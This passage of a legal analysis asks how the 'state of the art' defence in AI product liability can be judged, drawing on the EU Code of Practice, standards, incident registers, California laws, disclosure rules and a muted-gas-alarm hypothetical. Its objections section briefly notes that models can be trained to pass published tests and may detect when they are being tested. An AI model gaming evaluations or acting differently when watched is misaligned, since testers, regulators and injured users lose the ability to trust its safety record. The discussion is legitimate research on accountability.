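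The Code's definition is much closer to the European Court of Justice's standard of "most advanced" knowledge than to industry custom. A developer that has signed the Code would find it awkward to argue in court that the state of knowledge meant whatever its competitors were doing. The definition doesn't settle the liability question, though, because it describes what signatories promise to aim for and does not mention accessibility.

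The testing rules are more useful to a claimant. Signatories promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to bring out what a model can do and tends to do, and to test it with the tools and software that customers are expected to use. Testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If the developer knew that an appliance company would give the model months of stored memory, testing it with an empty memory would not match the expected use.

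The developer could reply that the Code never required this test. The four risks it names are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but one muted alarm would probably not count as one. The tenant can fairly answer that she does not need to prove a breach of the Code, because she is citing it to show that the method was publicly known. A published method is accessible whatever risk its inventors had in mind.

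The Code would also help a claimant use other yardsticks. Signatories agree to gather outside information, for example by reviewing research and incident databases, and to consider relevant releases from the EU's AI Office. A signatory would therefore find it hard to argue that it had no reason to check these sources.

The Code dates from July 2025. Its drafters wanted a procedure for updating it, including immediate emergency updates in very rare cases, according to a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's online collection, *AI Act Documents*. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety rules. Each signatory must review its safety framework at least once a year. Lawyers are still working out what parts of the Code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets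 only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

Following the Code does not prove conclusively that a developer has complied with the AI Act, so it should not be conclusive in a claim for damages either. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice", which is also the most sensible way for a court to use it.

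### Technical standards

Committees of engineers, company representatives and other specialists write technical standards through bodies such as CEN and CENELEC in Europe and ISO internationally. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the EU has since postponed those rules, partly because of the delay. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time given how quickly frontier models are replaced.

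The delays matter less for knowability than for compliance, because a test method is accessible once it appears in a public draft, even though the standard gains official status only on adoption. The standards' subject matter is a bigger limitation. The European standards concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how a company organizes its work. A court could infer from them that a careful developer keeps records and reviews its risks, but not that it should have simulated six months of memory.

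Older industries have more detailed standards than AI has so far. Kierans and colleagues cite DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which requires developers to document and trace their work throughout so that regulators can audit it. They argue that such rules helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. Aircraft software is easier to write standards for, however, because engineers specify in advance what it must do.

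### Government testers and the International AI Safety Report

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and publish some findings on no fixed schedule. A published finding is accessible from the day it appears. It is strong evidence against a developer because people who work for neither side wrote it before the lawsuit.

A test that found nothing is weaker evidence for the developer, because the testers may have had too little time or access, or may have been looking for something else. Both bodies concentrate on dangers to national security and public safety, so a clean report on cyberattacks would provide no evidence about household alarms.

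Access is the main weakness in Britain. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) praises the institute's work but stresses that it is not a regulator. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so the institute has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about incidents. The committee's list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of legal powers over access and of independent checks on safety claims.

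In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Center evaluate early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Secrecy is a problem, however. In August the White House and leading AI companies produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covers the complaints of smaller developers. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked President Trump to release the framework.

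A secret framework cannot serve as a yardstick because neither a rival developer nor the tenant could consult it. A confidential test result is similar to the unpublished laboratory research that Mr Justice Burton compared to the Manchuria example, except that the developer that received the result would have known about it.

The International AI Safety Report is public. Bengio chairs the group of about a hundred experts who write it, with advisers nominated by some thirty governments and several international organizations. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report reviews existing research, so nearly everything in it was already accessible, and a developer could not plausibly call it obscure. It also records where scientists disagree, which would help a court that accepted Advocate General Tesauro's view that even an isolated opinion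 can make a risk foreseeable. But the report covers broad categories of risk. It could show that researchers knew models behave differently in tests and in real use, but it is unlikely to describe anything as specific as a muted alarm.

Because Bengio had a role in both the report and the Code, their agreement is weaker evidence of what was knowable than agreement between two independent sources would be.

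### Public registers of incidents

Incident registers come closest to what the tenant needs, because they record specific failures and their dates. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on public submissions and human editors. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news reports, and both registers change continually.

Suppose an entry from May 2027 describes a hospital assistant that silenced a repeating oxygen alarm. By September, the household company could no longer say that nobody had thought of such a failure, but it could still argue, as Servier did about Mediator, that its own product was different.

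Entries in the incident registers vary in quality, and many rest on a single news story. A reporter can describe what happened to a patient without knowing whether the model, the hospital's software or a nurse was responsible. A court should therefore treat an entry as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a defect. Journalists also notice dramatic failures more than dull ones, so a missing entry proves little. Duties to report incidents could make the registers more complete.

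### Certification as a defense

The yardsticks discussed so far would only be evidence of what was knowable. A certification defense would give one of them a fixed legal effect by protecting a developer whose model had passed an outside audit. California considered such a defense but then backed away from it.

The first version of California's Senate Bill 813, in 2025, would have let private organizations certify AI models under the supervision of the state's attorney general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the effect as "civil immunity" for harm from a certified model, and the law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield". Under that version, the tenant would have lost if the model in her case had been certified when she was injured, even if one ordinary test could have exposed the fault. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813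 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify that a company is making a genuine effort.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. An amendment replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the version that became law on 9 September 2026 has neither. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to follow such a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

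Audits remain voluntary, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognizing auditors, so the rule on evidence will have little effect before then. When the legislature passed the bill, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that the federal government was unable or unwilling to assess AI's risks (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026).

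A full defense would have had another flaw. An auditor may charge a market fee under the final law but cannot make the fee depend on the result. That rule stops a developer from buying a good report, but not from hiring several auditors and showing the court only the best report. If each auditor has a 60 percent chance of finding a fault, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three misses it is

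1 − 0.60³ ≈ 0.78,

or 78 percent. Under the certification shield, one clean report could have ended the case. Under the rule that California adopted, the tenant can ask how many auditors the company hired and what the others found.

An EU country could not copy the defense, because the 2024 directive does not let national law add defenses. German judges had already declined to treat a safety mark as proof that a water heater's danger could not have been discovered.

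### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board.

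The accord created no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

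The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her example is a firm that audits controls it helped design. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

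In a lawsuit, these audits may matter more as evidence of what a developer knew than as a yardstick for what was knowable. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so a report describing the muted alarm would inform the company's directors of the fault. Under the French rule on a producer's actual knowledge, that would probably end the defense. A clean report would help the company only if the auditor had looked for this kind of fault. The accord singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.

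### Objections and replies

Developers help to write many of these documents. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. The companies that signed the accord will meet to set standards among themselves. The Code's drafters were independent but took comments from more than 1,000 interested parties. One of those parties, HackerOne, which sells security testing, says in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the final text includes many of its recommendations.

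Self-interest is a good reason to distrust an industry document that omits a danger, but a poor reason to distrust one that includes it, because companies have little to gain from inventing hazards in their own products. A court can also give less weight to standards that the defendants wrote alone. Such standards are close to industry custom, and following custom has not been a complete defense in America since The T.J. Hooper (1932), a case about tugs without radios.

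The objection that yardsticks lag behind the technology is harder to answer. By December 2026 the Code was 17 months old, and a company that updates its model monthly would have released 17 versions in that time. Some auditors already test more often, and Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. The Code instead defines the state of the art as a moving "forefront". That wording cannot go out of date, but a judge cannot determine from it where the forefront was on 20 September, so the parties would need experts to explain it. A yardstick specific enough for a judge to apply without experts will usually be out of date.

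A yardstick can also discourage further testing. If meeting it ended the case, a certified company would have no legal reason to pay for the €4 million memory test. The usual reply is to treat the yardstick as a minimum, so that the defense fails for any danger the yardstick records, but a danger's absence from it does not prove the danger was unknowable. This fits the European legal test, which is based on the most advanced knowledge from any source.

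Under the one-way rule, a developer that volunteers for an audit takes on a risk and gets little in return. Kierans and colleagues suggest a different reward, a cap on liability modeled on the American law for nuclear accidents. A federal body would certify developers that follow good safety practices, and the cap would encourage them to apply. This would at least avoid pretending that a danger was unknowable. But as they acknowledge of the nuclear law, a cap does not reduce the harm an accident can do, and some people injured in a large accident might go uncompensated.

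A developer can train its model to pass a public test. If a standard listed 50 alarm scenarios, the model might learn to handle those 50 and still wrongly mute the alarm in a scenario outside the list. Testers can publish the method and keep the questions secret, or write new questions each time, though secret questions do not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. When a developer raises the defense, a court should ask whether the published method would have exposed the fault, because the method shows what a competent tester could have done. The court should give little weight to a pass on the published questions.

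### Which circularity remains

External yardsticks do the most to reduce the circularity of expertise. They let the judge consult documents that other people wrote before anyone knew who would sue, rather than rely only on specialists whom the parties hired after the accident, many with ties to the industry. Experts still have to explain how those documents apply to a particular model, so some circularity remains.

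External yardsticks have less effect on the circularity of research. A yardstick that requires an existing test stops a company from benefiting by skipping it, but no yardstick can require a test that nobody has invented. Public bodies could invent some of the missing methods, though for frontier models they would often need access that developers can refuse.

External yardsticks barely reduce the circularity of evidence. No code, standard or register will contain the engineer's chat message about the muted alarm. The tenant can use these sources to prove what the company should have looked for, but she needs the company's own files to learn what it found.

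## Disclosure duties and shifts in the burden of proof

The tenant can learn what the household company found only if someone makes the company disclose it. Several laws now require frontier developers to publish or report safety information before any harm occurs. Other rules require a defendant to open its files once an injured person has sued, and let a judge presume facts that remain unclear from those files. Early disclosure can change what counts as discoverable because it can change what the whole field knows about AI models, while disclosure in a lawsuit mostly informs one judge.

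### Publishing and reporting before any harm occurs

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its main duties. Developers must post a report on their website before offering a new frontier model to others, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the bill's digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, these larger developers must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments.

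California's frontier AI law requires developers to report basic information about a new model, such as restrictions on its use. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outsiders. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing annual, anonymized reports on these incidents by 1 January 2027.

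New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act puts more of the information into confidential files.

| Law | What the public sees | What only the government sees | Start | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk framework; report on each new frontier model | Assessments of risk from internal use; incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Protects staff who work on the gravest safety risks |
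| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No rules of its own; general labor law applies |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Summary of the training material | Technical documentation; reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | EU whistleblower directive applies |

California's law would probably not cover the tenant's accident. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Her lawyer could argue that the accident qualifies, but a muted alarm fits that category poorly. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes one death or serious harm to one person's health, so the developer of a model with systemic risk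 might have to report her poisoning to the EU's AI Office.

When a developer posts a finding on its website, that finding counts against every other developer from that day. A published framework is just as accessible, but it usually describes procedures, so it is better evidence of which tests people knew about than of which faults they had found.

An incident report that one developer files with the state is harder to use against a rival, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and no competitor could have read them. The annual summary will be public, but it may appear months after the incident, and an anonymized line about "unexpected model behavior" would not tell a tester what to try.

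The same confidential report can hurt the developer that filed it. The developer's copy isn't privileged in a lawsuit just because the state keeps its own copy from the public. If the household company had reported muted alarms to the AI Office, it would lose its defense under the French rule on actual knowledge.

Developers may also redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The redacted material is not public knowledge, but a claimant's lawyer can learn from the description that it exists.

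Employees can fill some of the gaps. An analysis from the California Legislature describes SB 53 as strengthening protection for employees who report AI safety violations. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR or to an injured person's lawyer. The EU directive also covers contractors and former staff, and in limited circumstances it protects people who disclose information publicly.

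Britain has no comparable duties. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found gaps in British law, including a lack of incident reporting, inadequate redress and weak whistleblower protection.

### How Article 9 opens the files

For the engineer's chat message about muted alarms, the tenant needs a disclosure order. Article 9 of the 2024 directive sets out how she gets one:

1. She sues. The directive leaves any right to see files before a lawsuit to national law.
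2. She presents facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. The alarm's own event record and a hospital report of carbon monoxide poisoning might be enough.
3. She asks for relevant evidence that the company has at its disposal, such as test results, messages about alarms and usage logs.
4. The court cuts the request down to what is necessary and proportionate. It considers the company's secrets and the interests of third parties, who could include customers whose conversations appear in the logs.
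5. The company hands over the material. If the material is hard to follow, the court may order the company to present it in an understandable form.

The company can ask her for evidence too, such as the settings she chose for the system.

Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the defendant has to create by "compiling or classifying the available evidence". A court could therefore order the company to search its logs for muted alarms and produce a table of the results. It could not easily read those words as allowing it to order a new experiment, because an experiment creates evidence that was not available before. If the company never simulated six months of memory, there are no simulation results for the tenant to obtain under Article 9.

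Courts can order disclosure of trade secrets, but they can limit access to a few people, close part of a hearing, or allow only redacted copies. Recital 42 warns against "non-specific searches", and recital 43 leaves it to national law to decide how specific a request must be. This makes requests harder for someone who doesn't know what the company tested, because a request for "all tests involving alarms" might succeed in one country and fail in another as too vague.

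### American discovery

American claimants generally get more disclosure. A plaintiff in federal court must state a plausible claim in her complaint but doesn't need evidence for it yet. If the case survives, she can demand any relevant, unprivileged material, as long as the demand is proportionate to the case. Her lawyer can question engineers under oath and subpoena outsiders, including a testing firm or a rival developer. The federal rules also let a party ask to "test, or sample" what the other side holds, so her expert could seek access to a saved copy of the model. State courts have broadly similar rules.

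American judges protect trade secrets with orders that forbid lawyers to share material disclosed to them. A finding disclosed under such an order helps the plaintiff in that case but stays hidden from later plaintiffs. The finding therefore doesn't become accessible knowledge, even though the defendant can no longer deny knowing about it.

The sanctions also differ in how they affect knowability. If a company disobeys a discovery order, a federal judge can treat the disputed facts as established, possibly including that the company could have discovered the danger. Sanctions are harder for the plaintiff to obtain when the company has deleted data. The company must have had a duty to keep the data because it expected a lawsuit, and the plaintiff must generally prove that it intended to deprive her of the data before the jury may presume that the data was unfavorable to the company.

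### What the court may presume

Even with the files, the tenant may be unable to explain why the model failed. Article 10 of the directive keeps the burden of proving defect, damage and causation on her, but gives her five rebuttable presumptions.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | How it could arise here |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It refuses to hand over its alarm tests |
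| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The law required the product to keep a log, and it kept none |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | The model muted a gas alarm during a leak |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Gas poisoned someone whose gas alarm was silent |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Only an account of the model's inner workings would explain the failure |

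Lawmakers wrote the last presumption with AI in mind, and Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of complexity. A claimant must argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or describe the system's particular characteristics. She then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability.

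The tenant may not need so much help, because a model silencing a gas alarm during a leak looks like an obvious malfunction. The presumptions matter more for a user who says that months of conversation with a chatbot made their depression worse.

### When the records are missing

None of the five presumptions covers discoverability. If the company refuses to hand over the engineer's message, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can accept that presumption and still plead that nobody could have discovered the defect. It could call a professor to testify, truthfully, that nobody had published a method for finding such a fault, while withholding the message that would contradict the testimony.

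When a company disobeys a disclosure order, the directive does not require courts to infer anything about whether the defect was discoverable. The burden of proof partly makes up for this, because the company has to establish the defense and a judge may be reluctant to believe incomplete evidence. Recital 43 leaves other sanctions for disobeying an order to national law, and courts in many countries can draw their own inferences from a refusal.

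The presumption of defect also helps the tenant by making it harder for the company to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, because the company has to say what the defect was. If the company has withheld the records and the court has only presumed that some defect existed, the professor has no agreed fault to testify about. The company would first have to explain its own failure, which would invite questions about the records it withheld.

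| What the company did | Effect under Article 10 | Effect on the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test and refuses to disclose the result | Presumption of defect | Still open on the text, but hard to establish without the file |
| Ran the test and deleted the result before the lawsuit | Perhaps none, because the result is no longer at its disposal | Open; the company carries the risk of the missing evidence |
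| Skipped a test that existing methods allowed | None | Fails if the test would have shown the fault |
| Skipped a test that nobody had yet invented | None | May succeed |

A company's failure to make records matters less if the model still exists. The European test does not depend on what the company wrote down, so experts can run the old methods on a saved copy. They cannot do this if the company has deleted the copy, and the directive imposes no general duty to keep old versions. A missing log triggers a presumption only if another law required the company to keep that log. The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which may not include a household assistant, and the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

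A further presumption, that the defect was discoverable, would add little, since the company already bears the burden of proof on that point. It would be more effective to refuse the defense to a company that disobeys a disclosure order or destroys the relevant version of its model. National parliaments may have room to do this, because they set the sanctions. A developer would object that Article 3 forbids national rules stricter than the directive, and the European Court of Justice would probably have to decide.

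### American proposals

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would make AI systems products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective design or missing warnings. This would settle whether AI systems are products, the question on which the Florida and California chatbot cases began. It would do much less to settle whether a developer could have known of a risk. The bill follows the Third Restatement closely, imposing liability for foreseeable risks and leaving the burden of proof on the claimant.

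Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, out of concern about misuse, including cyberattacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, so it would work poorly against a company that didn't know about a risk because it hadn't looked for it.

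In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures that goes further. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a harmful output as the product of the model "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person". A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted unexpectedly. The household company, for example, could not argue that nobody had foreseen this particular muted alarm.

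Whether a risk was knowable would still matter elsewhere in the bill. Courts would judge defects in light of the state of the art at the time, a term the bill does not define. Following the state of the art would not excuse a model that fell short on control, safety protocols or testing. A claim for a missing warning would still require that the developer "knew or should have known" of the risk. The bill would therefore remove surprise as an excuse but leave the American argument about constructive knowledge largely in place.

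Its rule on records helps the tenant more. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference "on any factor under this section to which the missing records are relevant". The rule on warnings is in the same section, so a judge could arguably infer from missing records that the developer should have known of the danger. The claimant would not have to prove that anyone destroyed the records on purpose.

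Six years is short compared with the European limits, which allow claims for ten years after release, or 25 when an injury is slow to appear. Tsalidis also makes the inference optional ("may"), so a sympathetic judge could decline to draw it.

Kierans and colleagues would rely on documentation rather than shift the burden of proof. They want future NIST guidance to make developers document how they engage with safety problems, avoid leaving too much of the decision to automated processes, and include people with different kinds of expertise. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who talked to judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability. Such records could help careful developers defend against negligence claims, but under the European defense they would matter only as evidence of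 what existing methods could show.

### The Law Commission's consultation

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) opened a review of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, beginning with whether the definition of a product should include software. According to Wiggin's *Product liability Law Commission publishes terms of reference for wide ranging review*, the review would also examine whether to reconsider the state of the art defense.

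On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed keeping the existing defenses and updating them to work for digital products. It also proposed bringing AI systems within the definition of a product, however the supplier delivers them, and clarifying how courts decide whether a product is defective. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year.

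For cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", the Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism. In one possible form of risk sharing, a court that thought a claim 40 percent likely to be right would award 40 percent of the loss. A tenant who lost £300,000 would then receive £120,000. Today she would receive nothing. The Commission's list of key proposals does not specify a formula.

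Like the European presumptions, this one concerns defect and does not extend to knowability. How the law treats knowability will depend on the promised updates to the defenses. Under the 1987 Act, the test is still what similar producers could be expected to discover, judged at the time of supply. If Parliament changed only the date, that softer test would remain. Replacing it with the European Court of Justice's "most advanced" knowledge standard would matter more to the tenant than the new presumption.

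### One claim under four regimes

Suppose the household model goes on sale on 1 March 2027, and on 20 September it mutes an alarm in Berlin, Los Angeles, Newark and Leeds, and gas injures a tenant in each city. Before the launch, the company tested the model only with an empty memory, although a published tool could have simulated a long one. The company hands over all its files, which contain nothing about alarms. The experts are evenly divided on whether the tool would have exposed the fault, and the court cannot choose between them. Each tenant says the company should have warned its customers. For the Berlin case, suppose also that Germany has enacted its bill, and for the Leeds case, that Parliament has adopted the Law Commission's plan.

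| | Berlin | Los Angeles | Newark | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes |
| How does she get the files? | Article 9 | Discovery | Discovery | English disclosure rules |
| What help does she get with proving a defect? | Article 10 presumptions | None comparable | None comparable | A presumption in exceptional cases |
| Who must prove knowability? | The company | The tenant | The company | The company |
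| At what date? | Probably 20 September | 1 March | 1 March | Depends on the updated defense |
| Result | She wins | She loses | She wins | She probably wins |

The two American results depend on the court accepting the model as a product and on her proving the rest of her claim. In Newark, the court would then resolve the doubt against the company under *Feldman*. The Leeds result is less certain because the company could rely on the more lenient British wording if no developer had tested long memories.

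If the tool had instead first appeared in June, the Berlin tenant would still win on the better reading of the directive. The American tenants would have to argue that the company should have warned its customers after the sale. New Jersey's product liability statute recognizes such a duty for dangers that a manufacturer reasonably should discover later. The Leeds tenant would lose if the updated defense kept the date of supply as its cutoff.

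The burden of proof usually matters less than these cases suggest. In American civil cases, the party with the burden generally has to show that its version is more likely than not. If a jury thinks it 60 percent likely that existing methods would have revealed the fault, the tenant wins on that point in both Los Angeles and Newark, and if it thinks 40 percent, she loses on it in both.

Shifting the burden of proof changes many more results in countries with a high standard of proof. In Germany, a party generally has to convince the judge to a much higher degree than in New Jersey. A company that persuaded a Berlin judge that the defect in its product was 60 percent likely to have been undiscoverable would still fail to prove its defense, whereas the same evidence would be enough in Newark.

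### Cost and weak claims

Companies object to the expense. Freshfields, a law firm that responded to the Law Commission's early questionnaire, warned that overly dramatic reforms in favor of claimants would burden businesses and make Britain less attractive for investment and innovation. Searching years of logs does cost money, and this would burden a small developer more than OpenAI or Google.

But the present rules already burden claimants. The think tank IPPR's *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* argues that British civil procedure thwarts people who try to sue technology companies and reinforces corporate power. A disclosure duty limited to frontier developers would also spare most small firms. Frontier developers already keep many of the relevant records because they need them to improve their models.

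Weak claims are a more specific problem. Suppose a claim for €200,000 has a 5 percent chance of success, and disclosure and trial would cost the company €150,000. Fighting it costs the company on average

€150,000 + 0.05 × €200,000 = €160,000,

so it would save money by paying the claimant €50,000 to go away. Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation* (2026) makes a similar point about class actions that include everyone who does not opt out. Low-merit claims can be extremely expensive for defendants, and customers probably end up paying through higher prices. A single injured tenant is a long way from a class of millions, so the warning applies to her case only in part.

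Article 9 limits the danger by requiring a plausible claim before the company has to disclose its files. A court could also order disclosure in stages, starting with tests and incidents that involve alarms. Many European countries make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, which discourages hopeless claims. This deterrent is weaker in England, where a claimant who loses a personal injury case usually doesn't have to pay the defendant's costs.

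Settlement also has a disadvantage for the public, because the files stay private and there is no judgment to publish. Article 19 of the directive requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal courts, and the Commission will keep a database of them. A judgment that described how a model came to mute alarms would therefore become accessible knowledge for every developer.

### Secrets and dangerous findings

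Developers worry that a rival could learn their methods through a lawsuit. Within a single case, redaction and restricted access address most of this concern. They work less well when the trade secret is the test that exposed the fault, since the claimant's expert has to understand the test to testify about it and may later work for a competitor. A court could appoint its own expert instead, but specialists without ties to the industry are scarce.

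A public report explaining how to make a model help with a cyberattack could injure more people than it protects. SB 53 allows redactions to address this danger, and software companies commonly give the maker of a flawed program time to repair it before they publish the flaw. The danger is a good reason to delay or shorten a public report, but it doesn't justify withholding a finding from a regulator, or from a judge who can close the hearing. The objection is weak in the tenant's case, because a finding about a muted gas alarm wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

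A duty to keep records could also discourage testing further, because it covers only the tests that a company runs.

### Proving that nobody could have known

The fundamental objection to the European rule is that it requires a company to prove a negative. No developer can show that every conceivable test would have missed a fault.

Courts can make the task manageable by limiting it to methods that existed at the relevant date. The company would list them, apply them to a saved copy of the model, and show what a competent tester would have seen. The tenant could then name any method that the company had left out. Suppose the fault appears in one household in 20,000. If simulated households are independent of each other, the chance that a test of 400 of them reveals it is

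1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^400 ≈ 0.02,

or 2 percent. The company could prove that much with ordinary statistics.

The tenant would answer that simulating 60,000 households would have revealed the fault with a probability of about 95 percent. Whether the developer can prove that the fault was undiscoverable then depends on how large a search the law requires. The directive sets no number, so a judge would have to choose one, and a developer that can simulate 60,000 households in a weekend will find it hard to defend stopping at 400.
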